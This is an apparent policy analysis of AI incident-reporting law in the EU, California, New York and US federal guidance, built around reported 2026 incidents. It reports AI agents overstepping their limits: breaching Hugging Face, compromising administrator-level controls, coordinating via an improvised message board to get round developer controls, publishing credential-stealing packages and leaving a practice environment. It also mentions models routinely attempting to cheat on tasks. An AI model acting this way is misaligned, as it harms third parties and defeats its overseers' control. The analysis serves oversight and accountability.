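The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, and the only listed harm that plausibly fits the breach is serious harm to property. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, neither of which binds a court, avoid this problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch think this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, because the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", where a model copies itself out.

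The second difficulty is that the Act is usually read as applying only to models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, two days before the breach of Hugging Face began. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. METR estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. If the other 95% had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the Act did not apply.

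This seems the more worrying of the two difficulties, because developers will often test their most capable models long before they sell them, if they sell them at all. Bastians and Herbosch mention a competing view that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development. Under that view, the duties would cover unreleased products but not a model built purely for research.

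OpenAI's other reports to the EU don't follow an obvious rule either. According to Bastians and Herbosch, it did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. But it did report the takeover of the wiki, which nobody has shown to have caused measurable harm. It is hard to read the law as requiring a report of the wiki takeover but not of the registry incident.

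### Unable, not obliged or unwilling

An authority can lack a record because the developer couldn't produce one, because no law required it, or because the developer preferred not to. Each cause needs a different remedy, and all three appear in the incidents of 2026.

Anthropic could not have reported the false police tip in August because it didn't know about it. The missing parts of the OpenAI transcripts also reflect an inability to report rather than unwillingness. Large developers can afford better monitoring and logging, which would help with both problems.

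The reason California has no report on the Hugging Face breach is different. OpenAI had a detailed record and published much of it, but SB 53 did not require the company to report the breach to the state. Even if it had, the report could have contained very little. LawAI, a legal research institute with its own proposals for SB 53, points out that a developer need only state when the incident happened, why it is reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and add a "short and plain" description.

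Incentives mattered most where OpenAI knew something and had a choice about what to disclose, as with the weeks of silence about the wiki and the questions that METR agreed not to ask. OpenAI's explanation, reported by PYMNTS, is that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That may be true, but companies also have good commercial reasons to say little. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed and when the company found out, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI over the hack. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose more get more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

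Outside investigators face a similar problem. METR relies on good relations with developers, and it acknowledges in its report that worries about discouraging future cooperation affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR still stands by its conclusions.

It is often hard to tell whether a developer is unable or unwilling to produce records. OpenAI told METR that it could not feasibly reconstruct when every action occurred with the time and computing power available. But it did retrieve 20 exact times, so the obstacle seems to have been the resources needed to do this on a large scale. A company that must report only the incidents it detects also has a reason not to look hard for them. LawAI therefore wants a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make poor detection itself a breach of the law.

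### Wider duties, and the case for narrow ones

The most complete set of proposals comes from GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. He recommends that governments:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
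- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its developer
- specify what data developers must preserve
- pilot "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect those who report early and candidly
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

Most of these measures would have helped in July. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have learned days earlier who had attacked it. A preservation rule could have reduced the gaps in the transcripts, and LawAI proposes that developers keep evidence of an incident for five years. A mandatory investigation would also have let someone other than OpenAI choose the questions.

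The benefit of near-miss reporting is less clear. LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls. OpenAI found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July. If the requirement had been in force, the state's 15-day limit would have made the report due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended. Under New York's 72-hour limit, it would have been due on 8 July, leaving an official three days to understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop. This probably would not have prevented the breach.

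But somebody at OpenAI would have had to write the report, and its leaders might have learned about the message board in the process. Other developers could also have used the warning. METR notes accounts of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. LawAI says California's emergency office cannot currently pass an incident report to other developers exposed to the same failure.

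A vague duty to report near misses could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and each attempt might have to be reported. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, warns that if policymakers treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing, the result may be too broad to act on. This is a good argument against a vague definition but a weaker one against a list of observable events, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or attacking an outside system. Such events should be rare, and governments probably need to know if they aren't.

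US federal guidance of October 2026 takes a similar approach, though it is voluntary. According to Hoefer, it counts significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls as incidents even if nobody outside the developer is affected. It defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The word "foreseeable" still leaves a lot to the developer's judgement, as the decision of 27 June showed.

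Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A full report on the July breach would describe unpatched flaws in other companies' software, Hugging Face's private data and details of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI disclosed the first software flaw to the vendor before saying anything publicly, which is normal practice in security. A reporting law would need to protect this material once the authority has it. Arnold and Llerena say any disclosure law needs clear confidentiality rules, but they don't see confidentiality as a reason to collect less.

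METR estimates that its six days of work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI can easily afford that for a breach of this size, but spending as much on 20 incomplete visa forms would be wasteful. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, with details to follow, when a full report would interfere with containing the incident. For less urgent matters, they suggest periodic reports. This would keep the cost of wider reporting duties low for developers of this size, as long as governments reserve full investigations for a few serious cases.

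Safe harbours are harder to judge. Bastians and Herbosch also favour rewarding developers that report, and compare this to aviation, where people who report are protected from sanctions. A developer would have less to lose by reporting early, but overly generous protection could shield a company that had ignored warnings for two months. The rules could limit this by protecting the act of reporting while leaving the company liable for what it did before.

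## Can smaller firms and organisations that use AI meet the duties?

OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own agents. Hospitals, employers and small software firms are often the first to see that an AI system has hurt someone, but other companies hold much of the evidence about the system. In the triage case, the hospital could describe the patient but could not find out by itself which version of the model had produced the ranking.

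The AI Act leaves much of this split in place. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Those logs could be most of the record if the software runs on the hospital's own servers. But if it runs in the provider's cloud, the hospital may have little more than a result on a screen, and Article 26 doesn't require it to obtain the rest.

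Detection depends on the provider too. Deployers must monitor a system on the basis of its instructions for use. If the instructions don't mention that a tool does worse on elderly patients, staff have little reason to check for it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to act before any harm occurs. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. One tumour that the system misses and a doctor spots in time would probably not be enough, but a run of such errors might be. This is about as close as the Act comes to requiring reports of near misses, and the duty falls on the party with the least technical evidence. A hospital that reports a suspicion has to stop using the tool, perhaps before anyone can check whether the suspicion is right, so a small clinic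 with no other system has a good reason to wait for more proof before reporting.

### Getting evidence from a supplier

A small provider's access to evidence from its suppliers depends mostly on its contracts. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, as reworded by the Digital Omnibus, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Compliance includes reporting serious incidents, so a firm could use this article to ask for incident logs. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking the rule.

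But the two sides still have to settle the terms, and a 15-person firm that buys access to a model on standard online terms can rarely negotiate with a company thousands of times its size. Without an agreement, the smaller firm could itself be fined, because the duty to have one binds both sides.

To be of use after an incident, the agreement would probably need to cover:

- how long the supplier keeps each exchange with the model
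- whether the firm can fix the model version, or at least gets notice of changes
- how quickly a named contact answers after an incident, including at weekends
- whether the firm can run the same input again on the same version
- what the firm may pass on to the authority

Article 25(4) doesn't mention any of these specifically. The firm can partly solve the logging problem itself by saving its requests and the model's replies, provided it has a lawful basis for storing any personal data in them. It needs the supplier's help to keep the model version fixed and to explain the model's behaviour.

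Deployers are in a weaker position, because Article 25(4) covers a provider's dealings with its suppliers but not with its customers. A hospital that wants the logs has to negotiate for them when it buys the tool, and it is least likely to be thinking about incidents then.

An organisation can also become a provider without intending to. If a hospital sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank emergency patients, it has probably turned the assistant into a high-risk system and taken on the provider's duties, including Article 73. Under Article 25(2), the company that first sold the assistant must then supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The company doesn't have to provide this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave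 the hospital with the provider's duties and no right to help under Article 25(2). The hospital might still claim help under Article 25(4) as the buyer of a component, but it is unclear whether that claim would succeed.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, avoids some of these problems because the firm chooses the version and can log everything. But the firm may have nobody to ask why the model failed, so it needs engineers who can find out themselves. Article 25(4) still formally applies to developers who give away general-purpose models, because its exception for free and open-source components does not cover such models. However, it is hard to see how a developer would sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its files.

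### When the provider does not answer

Normally, a deployer that identifies a serious incident reports it and the provider investigates. But under Article 26(5), if the deployer "is not able to reach the provider", Article 73 applies to the deployer instead, with any necessary changes.

The Act does not define "not able to reach", and the Omnibus changed neither Article 26 nor Article 73. Under the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance, a deployer should consider itself unable to reach a provider that does not answer within 24 hours. An ellipsis in brackets follows, presumably as a placeholder for other cases. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a law firm's summary, describes the rule in the same way. The 24-hour test binds nobody today, because the deployer's duties start on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* shows.

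The test goes beyond the ordinary meaning of the Act's words. If a supplier's support desk has opened the hospital's message but not replied, most people would say the hospital has reached the supplier. The guidance won't bind a court even in its final form, but a cautious hospital would probably follow it.

If a hospital writes to a small supplier at 6 pm on a Friday, the hospital has the provider's duties under the draft by 6 pm on Saturday, even though the supplier's engineers will not read the message until Monday morning. The draft does not explain whether the duties pass back to the supplier once they read it. Article 26(5) does not release the provider from its duties, so the authority could receive two reports about one patient.

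The hospital could perform only part of what it takes on:

| Provider's duty | What a hospital could do in its place |
|---|---|
| Report within 15 days, or 10 after a death | File an incomplete first report from its own records |
| Establish a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Judge the medical side, but mostly guess at the software's part |
| Investigate and assess the risk | Interview staff and review similar cases, but not test the model |
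| Take corrective action | Stop using the tool, but not repair it or warn other customers |
| Tell the authority before altering the system | Leave its own settings alone, but not block the provider's updates |
| Answer the authority within 24 hours, under the draft | Keep someone available every day |

The transfer also gives the authority little extra warning, because Article 26 already requires the deployer to inform it immediately, which the draft again interprets as within 24 hours. The transfer mainly moves the investigation to the hospital. That makes sense if the supplier has gone bankrupt, because somebody has to find out what happened. If the supplier is merely slow, it would be better for the hospital to send what it knows and for the authority, which has legal powers the hospital lacks, to pursue the supplier.

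The deadline is only two days for widespread infringements, such as when one employer using a hiring tool unlawfully rejects the same group of applicants in three countries. If the two days start when the employer finds out, waiting 24 hours for the provider's answer takes up half of that time.

Under the Omnibus, if the hiring tool's provider also built the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the provider, but the employer stays under national supervision. An employer reporting in the provider's place would therefore probably file with an authority that has no power over the provider. That authority could ask the AI Office to step in, which would have up to four months to say whether it will.

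The Commission could still correct the 24-hour test. Under the amended Article 96, it must write guidelines on applying Article 26, with particular attention to smaller firms and local public authorities. The guidelines could limit the transfer of duties to cases where the provider has closed or has ignored several attempts at contact.

### Readiness and cost

No provider has yet had to file an Article 73 report, so any claim about readiness is a forecast. The consultancy RSM thinks readiness is low. It says many organisations lack central logging, records of model versions, a register of AI risks, and rules for escalating incidents that cover all the laws involved. Without these, it says, the deadlines will be "near-impossible to meet".

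This judgement needs some caution because consultancies earn money from compliance work. RSM's concern about supplying the template's detail within 48 hours also applies to only a small share of incidents, since providers have 10 or 15 days to report most harms and can begin with an incomplete report. The missing logs are a more serious problem, because more time won't help a firm that never recorded what its system did.

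EU lawmakers also think the Act has been expensive to comply with. In the recitals to the Omnibus, they write that delays in technical standards and national arrangements made the burden heavier than expected. They give no figures for what a small firm spends or what incident reporting costs.

Much of the cost probably does not depend on how many incidents a firm has. Even in a year without incidents, a firm has to set up logging, write procedures, find legal advice and arrange for someone to answer messages. Suppose a 15-person firm assigns one employee to this work half-time, or about 3.3% of its staff. A 3,000-person firm could assign ten people full-time, which is twenty times as many hours but only about 0.3% of its staff. These numbers are only illustrative, but smaller firms should need a larger share of their staff under most plausible assumptions.

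Small firms also find it harder to cover absences, and the 15-day limit still applies when the only engineer who understands the logs is on holiday.

Some organisations can build on reporting systems they already have. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires notification of certain personal-data breaches. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for essential and important organisations, requires reports of significant incidents on the same three-stage timetable as the Cyber Resilience Act. A firm with a working procedure for either has people who know how to notify an authority at short notice. But a data-breach procedure starts when someone has stolen, lost or exposed data, so it won't help much with a hiring tool that rejects the wrong people while working as usual.

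The AI Act's rules on overlap mostly help organisations that already report incidents under other laws. Under the draft guidance, banks and operators of critical infrastructure whose existing reporting duties are equivalent need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. A small firm that sells hiring software may have no such existing duties, so most of the work is new to it. Makers of some other products, such as lifts and toys, may have to report the same incident twice. The Commission's draft template has a field for mentioning other reports, as Freshfields notes, but filling it in does not replace those reports.

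### Relief for small firms

The AI Act makes several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises. The Omnibus extended some of them to "small mid-caps", firms that have outgrown that category but are not yet large. None of these concessions changes the deadlines or the content of an incident report.

| Measure | Who benefits | Connection with incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Small firms and small mid-caps | Investigators may have less to work from |
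| Quality management in proportion to size (Article 17) | All providers, especially small firms and small mid-caps | Allows simpler internal procedures for reporting |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management (Article 63) | Small firms without partner or linked enterprises | Depends on which parts the Commission chooses |
| Lower maximum fines (Article 99) | Small mid-caps, as already for small firms | May lower the penalty for failing to comply |

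The concessions on quality management come closest to helping smaller firms report incidents, because a provider's procedure for reporting serious incidents is part of its quality management system. A small firm could perhaps manage with a two-page procedure and a phone number, while a large firm would need a department. Article 17 still requires the "degree of rigour" needed to comply with the Act, so even a simple procedure must ensure that serious incidents are reported as the Act requires.

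The change in fines is larger. For most breaches, the maximum fine for large firms is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, while for small mid-caps it is now the lower. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. This reduces the possible fine for a missed deadline but gives the firm no more evidence to report.

Almost all of this relief is for providers. A small employer or private clinic that only uses AI faces lower maximum fines but has the same Article 26 duties as a larger organisation. A public hospital probably doesn't count as a small firm, however few technical staff it has.

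One change that does help deployers may also weaken reporting. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must only take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller enterprises. But where a tool's errors look like ordinary output, trained staff are the main way of detecting them, so a clinic that spends less on training may report fewer incidents because it notices fewer.

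The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The first high-risk rules apply three months after that deadline. If the Commission publishes at the deadline, a small firm that waits for the template will have only those three months to build its monitoring.

### Leaving small firms out

American states have mostly avoided these problems by leaving small firms out. California and Illinois require critical safety incident reports from all frontier developers but reserve their heaviest duties, such as Illinois's yearly audit, for large ones. New York's reporting duty covers only large frontier developers. For most firms, the computing threshold matters more than the revenue threshold. A company that builds a product on someone else's model will probably never train one using more than 10²⁶ operations,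 and a hospital will probably never train a large model at all.

This is reasonable if the dangers that worry these states come almost entirely from the largest models. Matias and Zhang (2026) dispute that in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. They also note that many people now use AI agents, and that many of these agents can browse the web or control a computer. They would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and the setting in which it works, and they want incident reporting to cover the whole chain from developer to deployer.

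The worm is good evidence that a dangerous system doesn't need a frontier model, but weaker evidence that small developers should have to report. Whoever released such a worm would not file a report, and, as Matias and Zhang point out, the developer of an open model usually cannot see what others do with it. The victims and deployers would see the damage. The argument therefore seems to support collecting reports from more kinds of organisation more strongly than it supports lowering the computing threshold.

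An obvious objection to a wider duty is that it would burden small firms most, because much of the cost is fixed. A start-up that spends 3% of its staff time on reporting can't spend that time on its product, and some start-ups might leave the market to larger competitors. This is a serious objection to giving a firm with 15 employees the same duties as a company like OpenAI. Matias and Zhang partly answer it by calling for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

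The harm a product can do depends on how many people use it and for what, and a very small firm can sell a triage tool to hundreds of hospitals. Exempting the firm would not remove the need to investigate when something goes wrong. If the EU freed small providers from Article 73, a hospital would still have to tell the authority about a serious incident, but nobody who understood the software would have to explain it. Cautious hospitals might then prefer to buy from larger firms, so the exemption could hurt some of the businesses it was meant to help.

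A better compromise would keep the reporting duty for small firms but require less of them. A small provider could send a short notice that identifies the product and version, describes the harm and includes the saved logs, and leave the analysis until the authority asks for it. The model's supplier would then have to answer technical questions directly. This would work only if the firm had kept logs, so the logging duty would still have to apply to firms of every size.

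Better evidence on whether small firms can meet reporting duties should soon be available. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* notes that the reporting rules for digital products, in force since 11 September 2026, have no exemption based on size or revenue and cover products already on the market. By December 2027, manufacturers of all sizes will have had almost 15 months of experience with these rules. The comparison is imperfect, since a security flaw is usually easier to recognise than a bad ranking, and the rules don't cover software that customers use only through a browser. But if someone records filing rates by firm size, the Commission could learn whether small manufacturers regularly file late or not at all before the first Article 73 reports are due.

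## Can authorities in the European Union and the United States handle the reports?

Providers will probably not file the first Article 73 report before December 2027. The market surveillance authority that receives it will have seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action. The provider may still be investigating then, so the authority's staff may have to decide whether to order a recall based on an incomplete account of software they have never seen.

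The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 70* requires member states to give their national authorities enough money, equipment and permanently available staff. The staff must understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authorities can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, ask for corrective measures and impose penalties.

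An authority could therefore get evidence that a hospital can't get from its supplier. But access to source code helps little if nobody at the authority can read it. A government can name an authority by law or decree without hiring any engineers, so a list of named authorities is weak evidence that they can handle reports.

### Which countries have an authority

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify some systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of public documents, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 countries had announced neither. It attributes the delays to disputes between agencies over powers (as in France), slow legislation (as in Luxembourg) and politics (as in Germany, which had an early election). None of these causes is a shortage of AI experts,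 which becomes a problem later, when an authority has to hire.

As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted 9 countries with both authorities in place, 12 partly ready and 6 with neither. *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian summary published by 72news.ru in November, reports a later count by Politico, in which 6 countries still had not chosen an authority and 10 had made only provisional decisions. That leaves 11 with final decisions.

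The two counts don't seem to use the same test, although they suggest slow progress since June. Politico put Hungary among the six countries with no authority, while the Institute had classed it as ready because a decree named a minister. Estonia is not among Politico's six, but ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the country has yet to make the necessary decisions. Estonia's minister for digital affairs, Liisa Pakosta, thinks it could make them at the start of the next parliament's term.

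The Institute's categories also understate how ready some countries are for incident reports, which go only to the market surveillance authority. Spain counts as partly ready because its notifying authority is still a proposal, but it set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023. The Institute's tracker gave these arrangements in June 2026:

| Country | Who would receive an incident report | Status |
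|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | Final |
| Ireland | One of 15 existing bodies | Final |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | Final |
| Spain | AI supervisory agency or a sector authority | Agency in place, draft law pending |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Draft law before parliament |
| Latvia | One of 12 to 14 authorities | Suggestion in a ministry report |
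| Austria | Nobody yet, though a service desk gives advice | No decision |

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a country that has not named an authority, as it has done under other laws. Agence Europe reported formal letters to 18 countries that had not appointed a coordinator for the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing. In November 2026, the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over authorities for the EU's deforestation law, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had named authorities for every product except rubber.

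But those four countries should have named their deforestation authorities by 30 December 2023, so the letters came almost three years after the deadline. With the same delay, letters under the AI Act would come in mid-2028, after the first high-risk rules apply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal procedures over the missing AI authorities, which suggests that the Commission had not yet done so.

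Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the recitals to the Omnibus give delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are fixed, so a country that is still not ready in December 2027 can't count on another extension.

Some of the authorities' other duties have already begun. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and victims can complain to the relevant authority or go to court. In a country with no authority, victims may only be able to go to court, unless the AI Office is responsible for the system. Elsewhere, handling complaints will give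 staff some practice before the first incident reports arrive, but will also take up their time.

### One authority or fifteen

Cyprus made its Commissioner of Communications the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies and made the enterprise minister the single point of contact. It also planned to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate those bodies.

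Suppose a hospital's triage tool and an employer's hiring tool both start making mistakes in the same week because a developer updated the model they both use. In Cyprus, reports about both tools would probably go to the same office. Its staff could notice the connection, but they might know little about medicine or recruitment. In Ireland, each report would more likely reach people who know the field, but nobody would see the pattern unless two of the 15 bodies compared their cases. The National AI Office could make sure they do, if it has the staff and receives copies of the reports.

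A firm must also work out which of the 15 bodies to write to. If unsure, it will presumably ask the single point of contact, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* notes that the Act mentions these contact points only briefly and does not define what they do.

Dividing the work among authorities also takes more specialists. If each of 12 Latvian authorities needed one expert in each of the seven subjects that Article 70 lists, Latvia would need 84 experts from a population of fewer than two million. Article 70 probably allows a country's authorities to pool this expertise. That is more realistic, but the authority that receives a report may then have to borrow an engineer from another authority within its seven-day deadline.

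Pakosta thinks central supervision at EU level would be the best solution. The case for this is strongest in small countries, where the same few engineers would otherwise have to deal with tools on sale all over Europe. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, adds that leaving enforcement mostly to national authorities could make it uneven. However, someone has to interview the nurse who used the triage tool, probably in her own language, and a national health regulator can do that more easily than an office in Brussels.

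National governments in the EU don't seem to favour central intake of reports. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes their joint position of October 2026 on reports of cybersecurity and data incidents, which calls for a national entry point in each country instead of the EU-wide portal originally proposed. This makes a single EU entry point for AI reports look less likely, though it does not decide where those reports go.

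A middle option is to keep reports national but share experts. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The national authorities have to ask for its help. The panel would help in a long investigation of a difficult failure, but an authority could hardly find the right expert, share confidential logs and get an answer in time for a seven-day decision.

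### Staff and money

Article 70(6) required every member state to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on its authorities' funding and staff, and to assess whether these resources were adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, a group of national representatives, which can make recommendations. Article 70(6) does not require anyone to publish the reports.

The first reports can't have been very informative for the countries that had not yet announced an authority. The next ones, due by 2 August 2027, will be the last scheduled check before incident reports can arrive. The first high-risk rules apply four months later, so a country that finds it has too few engineers will have little time to recruit more.

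To judge whether an authority is ready, an outsider would need to know how many people work on AI full-time, how many of them can analyse logs, and how much the authority can spend on outside experts and computing. For Ireland, the outsider would also need to know whether the 15 bodies received new posts along with their new duties. Without this information, nobody can tell whether an authority could deal with ten reports a week or only one a month, or whether Cyprus is better prepared than Ireland. Even with it, a government's assessment of its own funding calls for some caution, because the government has an obvious reason to find that funding adequate.

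The AI Office receives reports about the largest models, and staffing figures are available for part of it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates these models at 36 people in July. In September, the New York Times reported that the office's safety unit had about 40 people and that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

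Forty people may be enough to investigate rare incidents at a few developers. METR's investigation of the July breach took three people six days on site, with AI agents doing much of the reading. The AI Office could carry out several such investigations a year if it had comparable access and the right specialists. But the office also has to supervise the developers' risk assessments and, since the Omnibus, many of the products that developers build on their own models. From December 2027, the reports about those products will include ordinary failures, such as a hiring assistant that rejects the wrong applicants. These failures could be far more common than breaches like the one in July, and a team of model evaluators may not be well suited to investigating them.

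### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself.

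In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there were
- where they affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor

An authority that had received complete incident reports would already know the answers to the first two questions, which were roughly how many incidents there were and whether any had affected Europe. The Commission may have been checking facts it already had, and some of the incidents may not have been reportable. But the reports it had received were apparently not enough to answer basic questions, even about two of the world's best-known AI developers.

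On the other hand, the Commission noticed the gaps and used its powers to fill them, so its capacity exists in practice. It also brought the incidents to the Act's advisory bodies. In November the AI Office included incidents in a review of technical developments that it presented to the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders.

The next step, a formal investigation, has been slower. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says the Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. If the sources are right, a formal investigation would begin about five months after the July breach. Article 55 sets no deadline like the seven days that a national authority has under Article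 73.

A shortage of staff is only one possible reason for this, and more engineers would not help with the other two. The law is unclear, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, though the same sources suggest that the Commission could partly avoid this problem by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. An investigation could also worsen relations with the United States, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

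They would help the Commission check the reports it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about computing power and evaluation results. Incident reports need checking too. To test OpenAI's account of the weeks before the July breach, the AI Office would need access to internal messages and people who can interpret them.

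### California and New York

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters, receives the reports. SB 53 requires it to review developers' incident reports and to provide a channel for the public to report incidents. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. But the law does not expressly let the office demand logs, inspect a model or order a developer to stop a test. The attorney general can sue a large developer for penalties, but that happens after the event.

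The office therefore depends on what the developer chooses to put in its short description. It could ask for more, and a developer that wants good relations with the state would probably answer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request.

The public will see very little of the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised and aggregated information. Aggregation makes sense for hundreds of reports, but California's threshold is so high that the office might receive only two, leaving almost nothing to aggregate. The summary would also be hard to anonymise, because only a few companies build models of this size.

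The office's staff showed that they can compare an event with the legal definition when they decided that the July breach fell below the threshold. They had no report to analyse, so the case didn't test whether they could analyse one. They also get little practice because the office receives so few reports. The documents they read regularly are more likely to be the large developers' assessments of the risks from their own internal use of models. If six developers each send one every three months, someone who understands model evaluations has to read 24 a year.

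Developers do not have to file reports in New York until 1 January 2027. The final RAISE Act assigns the reports to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which will also publish annual reports. The department regulates banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity rules already require them to report attacks within 72 hours, so it should know how to receive urgent notices and keep them confidential. But its staff are used to reports of stolen customer data, and they would need a different kind of expert to assess a report that hundreds of AI agents had been working together to get round their developer's controls.

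### The federal process

The US federal government had no comparable process for receiving reports until October 2026. That month the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer writes that at the group's first formal meeting, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, got the job of designing the reporting process, which is meant to cover breaches, hacks and other incidents.

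On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Under the practices, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what their AI agents did, look for the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The document also creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

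A developer that followed these practices would produce a much more usable record than SB 53 requires. They address problems like the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts. But the practices are voluntary and the White House statement is not a law, so a developer can ignore both without breaking any rule. It is also unclear how Michael's process will fit with the three agencies' channels. A developer might have to report a serious incident to his office, one or more of the agencies, up to three states and the AI Office, each with its own definition.

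The federal definition will sometimes be hard to apply on the first day. An event is not a "control incident" if its primary cause was an outside attacker who directed the agent, for example through a prompt injection. Such a case belongs with ordinary cybersecurity incidents. But the developer may not yet know whether the agent followed hidden instructions or acted by itself. The agencies would do well to accept reports before the cause is known and sort them afterwards.

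One federal body has already received a report of this kind. Anthropic told the government about the 20 incomplete visa applications that its model had submitted, and the State Department said it had processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. This shows that a developer can find someone to tell, but the department was an affected organisation checking its own systems, which is much easier than finding out why the model left its practice environment.

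### Does the capacity exist only on paper?

Thirty-six experts from 12 countries discussed AI incidents behind closed doors in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly conference held in London that year. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the organisers' account of the session, has a chapter titled "Response capacity exists on paper only".

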